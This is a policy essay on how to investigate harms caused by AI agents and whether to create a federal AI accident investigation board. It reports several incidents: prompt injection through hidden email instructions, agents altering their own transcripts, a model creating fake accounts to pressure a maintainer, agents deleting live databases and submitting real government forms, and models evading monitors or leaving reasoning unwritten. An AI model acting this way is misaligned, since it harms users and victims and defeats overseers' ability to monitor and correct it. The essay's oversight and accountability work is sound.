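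The main example is EchoLeak, a security flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant with access to a user's email. An attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions, and Copilot would reveal the user's private information without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and public notices described what could happen but not why Copilot followed the instructions. It may have failed to distinguish the hidden text from the user's requests, or it may have identified the text as malicious and followed it anyway. Those two failures would need different fixes. Investigators would need the email, the model's written reasoning and the history of changes to Copilot's defenses to determine which one occurred.

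The table combines the evidence that Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping with outside records that could confirm it:

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Transcript | What the agent was told, what it read and what it did next |
| Tool and network logs | Whether the commands in the transcript ran, and what they changed |
| Exact model version and settings | Which model to test again, and who else is using it |
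| System instructions and connecting code | Whether the product's design encouraged the mistake or hid an error message |
| Permissions | What the agent was able to do, who allowed it and whether the job required it |
| Training history | Whether training rewarded the behavior, and when it first appeared |
| Cloud provider's records | Which account gave each command, from a source the agent could not edit |
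| Customer's records | What the user wanted and which safeguards were switched on |
| Victim's records | How much damage there was and when it began |

The last three rows matter even when the transcript is complete, because an agent may be able to alter its own transcript, as some of OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face case. The training history is usually needed later than the rest. It won't help a customer recover lost files, but without it a developer may fix one instance of a behavior and leave the tendency that caused it.

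*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) calls the analysis of AI incidents "nascent", and few public bodies have tried it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, did so after a failure in its own hacking tests in July 2026. Anthropic's Mythos 5 model submitted malicious code to an outside software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) first published a report on what had happened, then a separate study of why the model had done it. Reporting the events first lets an organization warn others quickly without guessing at the cause. Anthropic also did its own analysis.

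### Runs that do not repeat

The data in a crash recorder describe one event, and engineers can often test the same brakes again. Rerunning an AI agent is less reliable because a language model usually picks each word partly at random from the most likely candidates. Investigators can reduce the variation by using the original settings, but small differences in how the servers do their calculations may still change a word, and one changed word can alter what the agent does in the rest of a long run. The websites and files the agent used may also have changed.

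If an agent deletes the wrong file in one run out of 50, ten reruns would all go well about 82 percent of the time, so a developer could truthfully report that it had failed to reproduce the problem. Investigators would need about 150 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing the mistake at least once.

To reproduce a failure, investigators also need the same model, and developers change models often. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days, so anyone who tried to reproduce one of its conversations a week later would have been testing a different model under the same name. If a developer has withdrawn a model completely, nobody can rerun it unless the developer kept a copy and agrees to run it.

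The volume of text is another obstacle. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes a single test in which AI agents doing research generated almost 13 million tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need about 650 hours, or 16 working weeks, to read it all. Language models can do much of the reading, but Pilditch and colleagues warn that using them leaves analysts a lot of freedom in how they classify behavior, which makes their results harder to reproduce. Their software links each label to the passage it came from, so a person can check the important labels.

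### What written reasoning can prove

The written reasoning in a transcript is sometimes the best evidence of why an agent acted. If an agent writes out a plan to cheat and then carries it out, investigators have a good lead. But a model can reach a decision without writing down what led to it, and newer models can do more of their work this way.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported on December 2 that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. The research paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had anticipated. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working.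 The best result from earlier models was about six minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a separate estimate on a wider set of tasks, gave a similar range of roughly 15 to 40 minutes.

If a model can, without writing anything down, do math that would take a student 40 minutes, it could presumably also decide to delete a database without writing down the reason. AISI found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving a topic out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were explicitly instructed to do this, the result does not show how often they do it in ordinary use. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

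An investigator should give more weight to a damaging statement in an agent's written reasoning than to the absence of one. If an agent wrote "this may be the live database" before deleting it, that is strong evidence that it had the relevant information. But investigators cannot conclude that an agent missed the warning signs just because its reasoning doesn't mention them.

Asking the agent afterward is of limited help. The model composes its answer from the transcript, which the investigators already have, so the answer may be only a plausible guess. In tests by AISI, models that acknowledged doing what the institute counted as cheating often said it was allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. A model trained to be agreeable may also make the opposite error and admit to whatever an angry customer accuses it of.

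Actions are harder to fake than explanations, but they can be ambiguous. AISI told models to try to escape from simulated test environments while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest environment, 45 percent of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models, according to 凤凰网. The 45 percent figure excludes the 64 percent of runs in which the model refused to try. An investigator should learn more from the actions than a live monitor does, because the investigator has more time and usually knows that something went wrong.

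A model's internal calculations might eventually provide better evidence. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists them as one source of oversight, along with written reasoning, actions and messages between agents. Investigators with the same model and the complete input could largely recreate those calculations, which is another reason to preserve both.

### An agent deletes a database

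On April 24, 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the customer database of PocketOS, a small software company, along with the backups. The agent did this with one command in nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. By the founder's account, reported in Techzine, the agent ran into a problem with credentials and used an access token, a kind of password for software, that was meant for a limited job but carried broad permissions. The case involved four companies: PocketOS, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, the model's developer Anthropic, and the cloud provider Railway. The case's entry in the AI Incident Database relies on press reports, which do not establish how much of the blame belongs to the model and how much to the token.

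A hypothetical case shows how investigators could find out what went wrong. A company that rents out boats keeps its bookings with a cloud provider. At 2 p.m. an employee tells a coding agent to "clear out the old test bookings." The agent finds an access token in a settings file, deletes a database called "bookings-old" and reports that it has finished. Despite its name, the database contained the live bookings, because the company never renamed it after moving to new software. The employee notices the loss at 2:10.

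Everyone's first instinct will be to cancel the token, restore a backup and perhaps tell the agent to repair the damage. The company does need to stop the agent and cancel the token at once, but it should save a copy of the token's permissions as it does so. It should restore the backup to a new location and leave the damaged system alone. It should not give the agent more work, because the agent could overwrite evidence. Before 3 p.m., it should also ask the other companies to preserve what they hold:

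| Who holds it | What to preserve in the first hour | How it could disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Boat company | The exact request, the agent's files, the settings file, the token's permissions, and backups | Staff start repairs or change the settings |
| Maker of the coding agent | The full transcript, system instructions, software version, and any approval the employee gave | The product updates itself, or the session closes |
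| Model developer | Its own copy of the inputs and outputs, and the exact model version and settings | The logs expire, or the contract says not to keep any |
| Cloud provider | A log of every command sent with the token, and the deleted data if they are recoverable | The provider permanently erases deleted data after a set period |

The boat company may have no contract with the model developer, so it might have to send its request through the agent's maker. A standard emergency contact for such requests would save time.

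Investigators can then rerun the job on a copy of the system with invented bookings. They should count how often the agent tries to delete the live database, whether or not it succeeds. Otherwise a token that blocks the command would make the model look more careful than it is. The results might look like this, with 100 runs of each version:

| Version of the job | Attempts to delete the live database |
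|---|---|
| Everything as it was | 12 |
| Token cannot delete databases | 11, all blocked |
| Live database clearly labeled | 1 |
| Previous version of the model | 2 |

The agent tried to delete things about as often with the restricted token as with the original, so the broad permissions did not cause the attempts. But they allowed the attempts to succeed, so a narrower token would have prevented the loss. If the attempts had almost stopped with the restricted token, investigators might have suspected that the agent took broad permissions to mean it was allowed to delete things.

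The misleading name explains most of the attempts, and the boat company is responsible for the name. But the previous model made only two attempts under the same conditions, so the developer should find out what changed in training. Investigators could also give the job to a few human engineers. If several of them deleted the same database, it would be harder to call the agent's mistake a defect. The loss therefore can't be blamed on the model alone or the permissions alone, and each company has something to fix.

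To save time, investigators could start each rerun from the point in the saved transcript just before the agent chose what to delete. This would test that decision but miss any earlier step that contributed to the error.

### After 30 days

Suppose the database held last season's bookings, and nobody opened it until an accountant needed it 45 days after the deletion. In May 2025, Anthropic kept its business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, according to Ezell and colleagues. It could keep them for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies, but an accidental deletion doesn't violate a policy, so the 30-day limit would still have applied.

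If all the companies' transcripts had expired after 30 days, investigators might still have the cloud provider's log. Like a crash recorder, it would show what happened and when. It would not show whether the agent had checked the contents of the database, seen a warning, or read a file containing malicious instructions. Investigators could rerun the job using the request as the employee remembered it, but if the agent behaved well this time, they could not tell whether the original request or files had been different. If the boat company blamed the model and the developer blamed the token, neither could prove its claim.

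Official investigators seldom act quickly enough to get records that are kept for only 30 days. NHTSA sent its detailed questions to Waymo 72 days after the robotaxi passed a school bus in Atlanta. If Waymo had kept its data for only 30 days, it would have deleted the records of that incident six weeks earlier.

### Privacy, trade secrets and storage costs

Privacy is the strongest objection to keeping more records. An agent's log may contain private emails, passwords or medical files, and a company that stores logs for years risks having them stolen. Ezell and colleagues propose that developers keep complete logs for a limited period and extend it if an investigation becomes necessary. Developers would set a longer period from the start for agents that do riskier work, such as handling people's money. Incident reports would contain only redacted extracts, and investigators could ask for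 the rest.

A developer could also keep a short record of commands, times and credentials after deleting the full text. This would resemble the European compromise on crash recorders, which store enough data to analyze an accident but not to identify the owner. Keeping identities out of an agent's record would be harder, because a command can contain a customer's name.

Some business customers have contracts under which the developer stores nothing. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may then be impossible, and suggest limiting who can get such a contract. It might be better to let hospitals and law firms have these contracts but require them to keep the logs themselves. This would keep patients' and clients' information from the developer while preserving the evidence.

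Developers also have trade secrets, and a competitor could learn a great deal from their system instructions and training records. But investigators can examine this material without publishing it, as NHTSA does with Waymo's design documents. Ezell and colleagues suggest letting investigators work on the developer's premises or through a specially built connection to the model. They also point to the British and American government institutes that tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release.

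Complaints about storage costs are more reasonable for cars than for most agents. CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), from the association of European car-parts suppliers, warns that excessive requirements could raise cloud storage costs. Cars produce a lot of video and sensor data, whereas an agent's transcript is mostly text. At four bytes per token, the transcript of the 13-million-token test would take up about 50 megabytes, which would cost about a cent a year to store at 2 cents per gigabyte a month.

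Even a developer with a million runs of that size every day would pay about $365,000 a month to store a year of them, which is little compared with the cost of running the agents. Screenshots and copies of whole disks take more space, so it makes sense to keep those for less time unless something goes wrong. Keeping old models usable could also cost more, because somebody has to maintain the software and hardware that run them. A developer could limit that expense by storing a withdrawn model and running it only for a serious investigation.

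## Proposals for an AI accident investigation board

Investigators can use saved logs only if they can obtain them, and no American agency is responsible for obtaining them after an AI agent causes harm. In September 2026, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, called for a federal body modeled on the NTSB to take on that job. It could compel documents and testimony, examine the AI systems involved and bring in outside experts such as METR. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes at length from the Guardian article in which they made the proposal.

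Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, list inquiries into the break-in at Hugging Face by the FTC, a Senate subcommittee and a group of state attorneys general, as well as separate state inquiries in Alabama, California, Florida and Montana. But these officials make or enforce laws, and none has the job of explaining to the public why the agents acted as they did. OpenAI may also have to answer much the same questions several times. Arnold and Llerena would avoid this by giving one agency priority.

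### The main proposals

The bill closest to the idea of an AI accident investigation board is Senator Ed Markey's Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act. According to Johnson (2026), in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*, the board would have five members, no more than three from one party. The President would appoint members to five-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation. The board could subpoena witnesses and would employ its own engineers and forensic experts, but it would not assign legal fault.

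A bipartisan bill followed in November. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, reported that lawmakers had proposed it, along with safeguards for the government's own AI agents, amid a series of technology outages.

Other bills deal with reporting or emergency powers. Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would require developers to report certain dangerous incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days of discovering them. The department would have to inform Congress of the most serious ones within 48 hours. PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026) lists theft of a model's weights and attempts by a model to evade human oversight among the reportable incidents. Moran also sponsors the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order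 emergency action against systems that could cause catastrophic harm, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

Two older proposals came from outside Congress. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, recommends combining mandatory reports from companies with voluntary reports and reports from the public, and having an independent agency investigate significant cases. The Aspen Policy Academy, a training program, designed an investigation process for Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which exempts some companies from state rules while they try out new products. Those companies would pledge to publish the findings of an investigation, according to StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and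 investigate?*

| Proposal | What triggers it | How officials get evidence | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arnold and Llerena | A serious incident that meets a clear trigger | Compelled documents and testimony, and examination of the systems | Expert findings |
| Markey's bill | Hacks by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, and near misses | Subpoenas | Findings without legal fault |
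| Moran's reporting bill | Listed events, such as evading oversight | The developer's own report | A warning to Congress |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A risk of catastrophic harm | Developers' incident reports | An order to slow, suspend or shut down a model |
| CSET | A significant AI incident | Mandatory, voluntary and public reports | Safety recommendations |
| Aspen Policy Academy | Direct harm from a generative AI system | Cooperation between the state, developers and experts | Published findings |

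None of the bills has become law, and another bill for an AI Safety Board failed to pass the Senate in September. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce their bills.

The next Congress may be more receptive. Democrats take over the majority in January (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). Johnson (2026) reported in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* that at a hearing on December 2, House Democrats signaled that they would investigate AI companies and seek new rules, while Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws. Still, seven of the 26 founding members of a new House caucus on AI safety are Republicans, including Moran, its co-chair (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety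 caucus amid rising security concerns*).

### Learning and punishment

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, looked at how nine American industries report incidents, from nuclear power to pesticides. They break the design of a reporting system into seven choices:

- its goal
- who sends and receives the reports
- whether they concern safety, rights or security
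- how close an event must come to causing harm
- whether reporting is mandatory
- whether reporters are anonymous
- what the recipient does next

The goal of a reporting system affects most of the other design choices. A system can help people learn from failures or hold companies accountable, but Wei and Heim found that systems rarely do both, because a company that expects a fine will not volunteer much information. They suggest that policymakers may need a separate system for each purpose.

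*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) points out that a candid report could also help a plaintiff or prosecutor. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, recommends testing "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give companies some legal protection for reporting early and frankly.

It is difficult to decide how much legal protection to give developers that report accidents. Suppose an agent wipes a clinic's appointment records, and the developer reports that its staff had seen the same behavior twice before. A broad safe harbor might excuse the developer from paying the clinic, which would be unfair and would reward companies for reporting harm instead of preventing it. A narrower one would keep the report and the board's analysis out of the clinic's lawsuit but let the clinic's lawyers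 demand records of the two earlier incidents. Federal law already treats NTSB investigations roughly this way. Companies still wouldn't be completely candid, because a lawyer who had read the board's findings would know which records to request, but the narrower version seems the better compromise.

A board that doesn't assign blame still has to examine management decisions. Nguyen and colleagues warn that an inquiry into "rogue" agents can help the company defend itself if investigators treat the model's behavior as the cause and ignore the decisions that made it possible. The NTSB avoided this in Tempe, where it investigated Uber's staffing and safety culture without deciding whether anyone was guilty. An AI board's legal mandate should explicitly cover management decisions, because the terms OpenAI agreed with METR excluded most of them.

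The same conflict arises over remedies. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, companies that broke the rules could face penalties of up to $20 million a day, according to *OpenAI cyber incident fuels Capitol Hill action*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were also considering letting the government block unsafe models. Somebody probably should have these powers, but if the investigators had them, engineers would be as guarded in interviews as they would be in court.

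The board could instead refer urgent dangers to a regulator and make recommendations about everything else. Private companies can ignore the NTSB's recommendations without replying, and AI developers should not be able to do the same. GovAI would require developers to plan how they will fix a failure and have officials check that they fixed it. Even requiring developers to answer each recommendation publicly, with reasons, would make it harder for them to quietly ignore the board.

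### What should set off an investigation

Markey's bill responds to recent break-ins by AI agents, but it may not clearly cover them. According to Johnson, the board would review hacks that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure. Hugging Face is a private company, so it is debatable whether its servers count as either. The board might still be able to review the Hugging Face break-in through its power to examine weaknesses in the AI supply chain, or as a near miss. California's law has a similar problem. According to GovAI, state officials said that the break-in did not meet the threshold for a mandatory report.

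Federal guidance published in October offers a better starting point. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote it as voluntary advice for companies that train and test advanced agents. As Hoefer explains, it defines a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. The definition doesn't require harm to anyone outside the company.

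This definition would probably cover an episode Anthropic disclosed in October. One of its models was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems. A rule based on damage would therefore not cover the episode, even though an agent that mistakes a live system for a test could do much more harm elsewhere.

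The guidance excludes cases in which an attacker's instructions were the main cause. This exclusion makes sense for classifying incidents afterward, but it would be a poor rule for deciding what to investigate, because it may be unclear at first whether an agent followed malicious text or made its own mistake. A board should therefore have jurisdiction over both kinds of incident.

The board should also be able to investigate deaths linked to chatbots. A board limited to hacking would leave the Raine family relying on a lawsuit, as they are now. Wei and Heim's framework helps here because it separates security incidents from those that concern safety or people's rights. CSET's proposal is broad enough to include all of these, and the Aspen framework covers biased decisions and unsafe recommendations. Opening the board to every kind of harm need not give it too many cases, because it would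 not have to investigate every report, just as the NTSB investigates very few of the crashes that companies report to NHTSA.

A sensible law would therefore require companies to report many incidents but require the board to investigate only a few of the worst, such as an agent breaking into another organization. The board could decide which of the others to investigate. It might investigate one chatbot death because the logs show signs of a fault that affects many users, and leave other deaths to the courts.

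### Failures inside the laboratory

The Hugging Face attack began in a test, so a board that covered only released products would have missed it. GovAI recommends that reporting rules cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, as well as near misses.

Developers can reasonably object that they deliberately provoke bad behavior in tests so that they can correct it before release. Requiring them to report every such result would overwhelm the board and might discourage difficult tests. Whether a result must be reported could depend on whether the agent stayed within the test. If a model tries to steal a fake password that researchers planted, the test is working as intended. If it gets onto the open internet or disables a real monitor, the company has lost control of the experiment and should report it, even if staff stop the agent before it harms anyone. Companies could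 report less serious near misses as regular totals with a few examples.

### Deadlines and access

A reporting deadline that runs from discovery may start long after the event. In July an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip, which TechCrunch reported was about a homicide. Hoefer writes that Anthropic detected it in late September and that the police heard about it in early October. Moran's seven-day deadline would have started only in late September, after a log kept for 30 days had expired. A reporting deadline therefore needs to come with duties to monitor agents and preserve their records, which is why GovAI wants the law to specify what data developers must keep.

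The victim of an incident also has to be told about it. In June, OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal used by Services Australia, a government agency. OpenAI learned of the breach in August, and Australia's prime minister said the company sent its findings to a general government email inbox on September 10. The Australians would have learned nothing from a prompt report to the Commerce Department in Washington unless an American official had passed it on.

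*Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) reports that, after the Hugging Face disclosures, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators access comparable to that of their own employees. If they keep this promise, evaluators will see much more than METR did on its first visit, when OpenAI selected the transcripts. But employees normally cannot read whatever files they like or publish what they find. A board with subpoena power could demand the specific records it lacked, including those that made executives look bad. Arnold and Llerena also want investigators to be able to examine the systems themselves, a power the board would need to rerun a model that the developer had withdrawn.

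### One board or several

AI agents work in so many industries that an AI board could compete with almost every other safety agency. One alternative is to give each agency its own AI specialists. Britain has taken this approach to self-driving vehicles. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors who investigate incidents involving authorized vehicles to reduce risk rather than establish blame. They can demand information and enter premises. In 2025 the government planned to bring the whole act into force in the second half of 2027, so the inspectors have no track record yet.

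The British inspectors will know a lot about vehicles, but they could not investigate the same language model after it caused harm in a bank. If each industry had its own inspectors, they might also investigate five failures of one model without realizing that the failures shared a cause. To address this, CSET proposes that a central authority set minimum reporting requirements that other agencies could adapt.

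The simplest way to divide investigations would be to leave accidents with the agency that already handles them and have the AI board lend its experts. For example, the NTSB would lead if an AI agent sent two freight trains onto the same track, while the AI board would lead if an agent erased a hospital's records. The AI board should receive the reports about AI in both cases so that it could spot patterns.

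An accident may involve several companies even when it involves only one agency, as with PocketOS's deleted database. The board could use something like the NTSB's party system, so that each company could point out what the others had omitted. The board should also take reports from more than one source. Wei and Heim cite a study of aircraft collisions with birds and other wildlife, which estimated that 91 percent were reported to the Federal Aviation Administration. One system supplied most of the reports, but at least ten others contributed.

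Employees are another source of information, and they may need protection from their employers. The aviation agency runs at least eight voluntary reporting programs for different groups of workers, such as pilots and technicians. An AI board could accept confidential reports from a developer's staff, separate from the report the company must file. OpenAI's staff could have used such a channel in May, when some first saw the improvised message board.

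Incidents that cross borders are harder to investigate, because an American board could not subpoena an Australian agency, and an Australian board would struggle to get documents from a company in San Francisco. Under an aviation treaty, the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries where it was designed, built and registered can send representatives. A similar rule for AI could have let Australia lead the inquiry into its breached portal while an American board obtained OpenAI's records. Without a treaty, governments could start by agreeing to exchange evidence, provided that each protected the other's confidential material.

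### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States has already tried a board for digital failures. President Biden created the Cyber Safety Review Board by executive order in 2021 to study major hacks. Some of its 15 members worked full-time in the private sector, according to The Washington Times (2024). The board published three reviews, which covered a flaw in the widely used Log4j software, a group of young hackers known as Lapsus$, and a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service.

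The Microsoft review, from April 2024, shows what an outside board can add to a company's own account. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It also found that Microsoft published a probable cause in September 2023, told the board two months later that this explanation was inaccurate, and corrected it publicly only in March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it.

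The board did this without subpoena power, so it depended on companies agreeing to talk. Microsoft had reasons to cooperate, since the government was both a customer and a victim. A developer without such ties could have refused. The Biden administration asked Congress to make the board permanent and give it subpoena power. DHS's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) contained the proposed text, but Congress did not pass it. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed the members of all of Homeland Security's advisory committees, including the review board, which was then studying Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies.

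An executive order is too weak a basis for the board, because the next President can revoke it in a day. Markey's design is stronger because it gives members fixed terms and limits how many can come from one party. But after the Supreme Court's decision of June 2026, a President might still be able to dismiss those members. Congress could reduce the damage by requiring the board to publish its factual evidence within a few months of opening a case, so that at least some of the findings would already be public if the members were dismissed.

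Where the board sits in government also matters. The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put a senior official at the Department of War in charge of designing the disclosure process. That department may be well placed to respond to a dangerous hack, but it is poorly suited to judge a failure in a system it uses. The Commerce Department, where Moran would send reports, has relevant expertise at NIST, but it also promotes American industry. Congress separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation for a similar reason.

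### Experts who do not depend on developers

Part-time members from industry gave the Cyber Safety Review Board knowledge it could not easily have hired, but a member has a conflict of interest if their employer competes with the company under review or sells to it. The problem would be worse in AI, because few people know how to investigate the largest models, and many of these people work for the developers, own stock in them or hope for access to their models.

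The government can't match the salaries at AI companies, but it doesn't need hundreds of people. Britain's AI Security Institute has shown that a public body can recruit staff able to analyze an agent's failure. An American board could employ a permanent core of investigators and borrow specialists from universities and groups such as METR for particular cases. Core staff should not own shares in developers and should have to wait before joining a company they have investigated. Borrowed experts could disclose their ties and leave the final analysis to the board's employees. The board would still need the developer's engineers to explain their systems, but it would direct their work.

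### What the developers want

OpenAI now says it wants mandatory national rules, including incident reporting, independent assessment and prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls, according to Stanciuc (2026), *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. A few days later, the company endorsed mandatory independent audits in the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that OpenAI had not previously backed a federal requirement for outside assessment.

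Stanciuc is skeptical, noting that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. One possible motive is that a large developer can afford compliance more easily than its smaller rivals. The requests are still useful, because OpenAI will find it awkward to oppose incident reporting later. But they don't include an independent investigator. An auditor checks whether a company's precautions meet a standard, usually on a schedule agreed in advance, and might never ask why an employee let a particular test continue on June 27.

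The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, emphasizes getting timely information to the right people. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) includes loss of control among the dangers that make this necessary. Sharing information would help one developer block an attack that another had seen, though the public might learn nothing about the attack.

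Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders that voluntary commitments reach only as far as the companies allow. They asked for mandatory, independent audits and for Congress to let states keep stronger rules. The last request matters for incident reporting because the Senate negotiators' draft would override state AI laws.

### Cost, secrets, politics and speed

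White reported in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents* that members of a House subcommittee suggested existing law might be enough to deal with AI-driven attacks. Existing law may well be enough to punish a company whose agents break into another company's computers, but it doesn't make anyone responsible for finding out why the agents did it.

A board would cost a modest amount. Sixty employees at an average of $400,000 each, including benefits and overheads, would cost $24 million a year. METR and Redwood's investigators used about $400,000 of computing credits on the Hugging Face case, so ten investigations of that size a year would add $4 million. The total of $28 million is less than a day and a half of the maximum daily penalty under the AI Kill Switch Act.

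Developers can reasonably worry about leaks. A board's files might include unpatched software flaws, details of how a model works and customers' private data, which would make them attractive to foreign spies. Arnold and Llerena propose legally protecting some confidential information and limiting each inquiry to the incident itself. The board could also leave the most sensitive material on the developer's premises. These measures would reduce the risk but not remove it, so the board should collect only what it needs.

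The hardest objection to answer is that the board could be misused politically. A President could push it to investigate a company he dislikes or to leave a friendly one alone. Clear rules on which events it must investigate help with both problems, because they give the board less room to pick its targets and make a failure to open a case obvious. Denying the board the power to punish also limits the harm it could do. Even so, a hostile investigation can damage a company's reputation before it reaches any conclusion, and no appointment rule can guarantee that members will be fair.

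Finally, an investigation that takes the NTSB's usual 12 to 24 months might finish after people have stopped using the model. The findings could still be useful, since developers often keep their training methods and security practices from one model to the next, but other companies need a warning sooner. The board could publish the basic facts within about a month, as METR and Redwood did after their first visit to OpenAI, and publish the causes once it had rerun the agents and questioned the staff. The board would sometimes have to correct the early version, but that is a smaller problem than leaving other developers to repeat the mistake.
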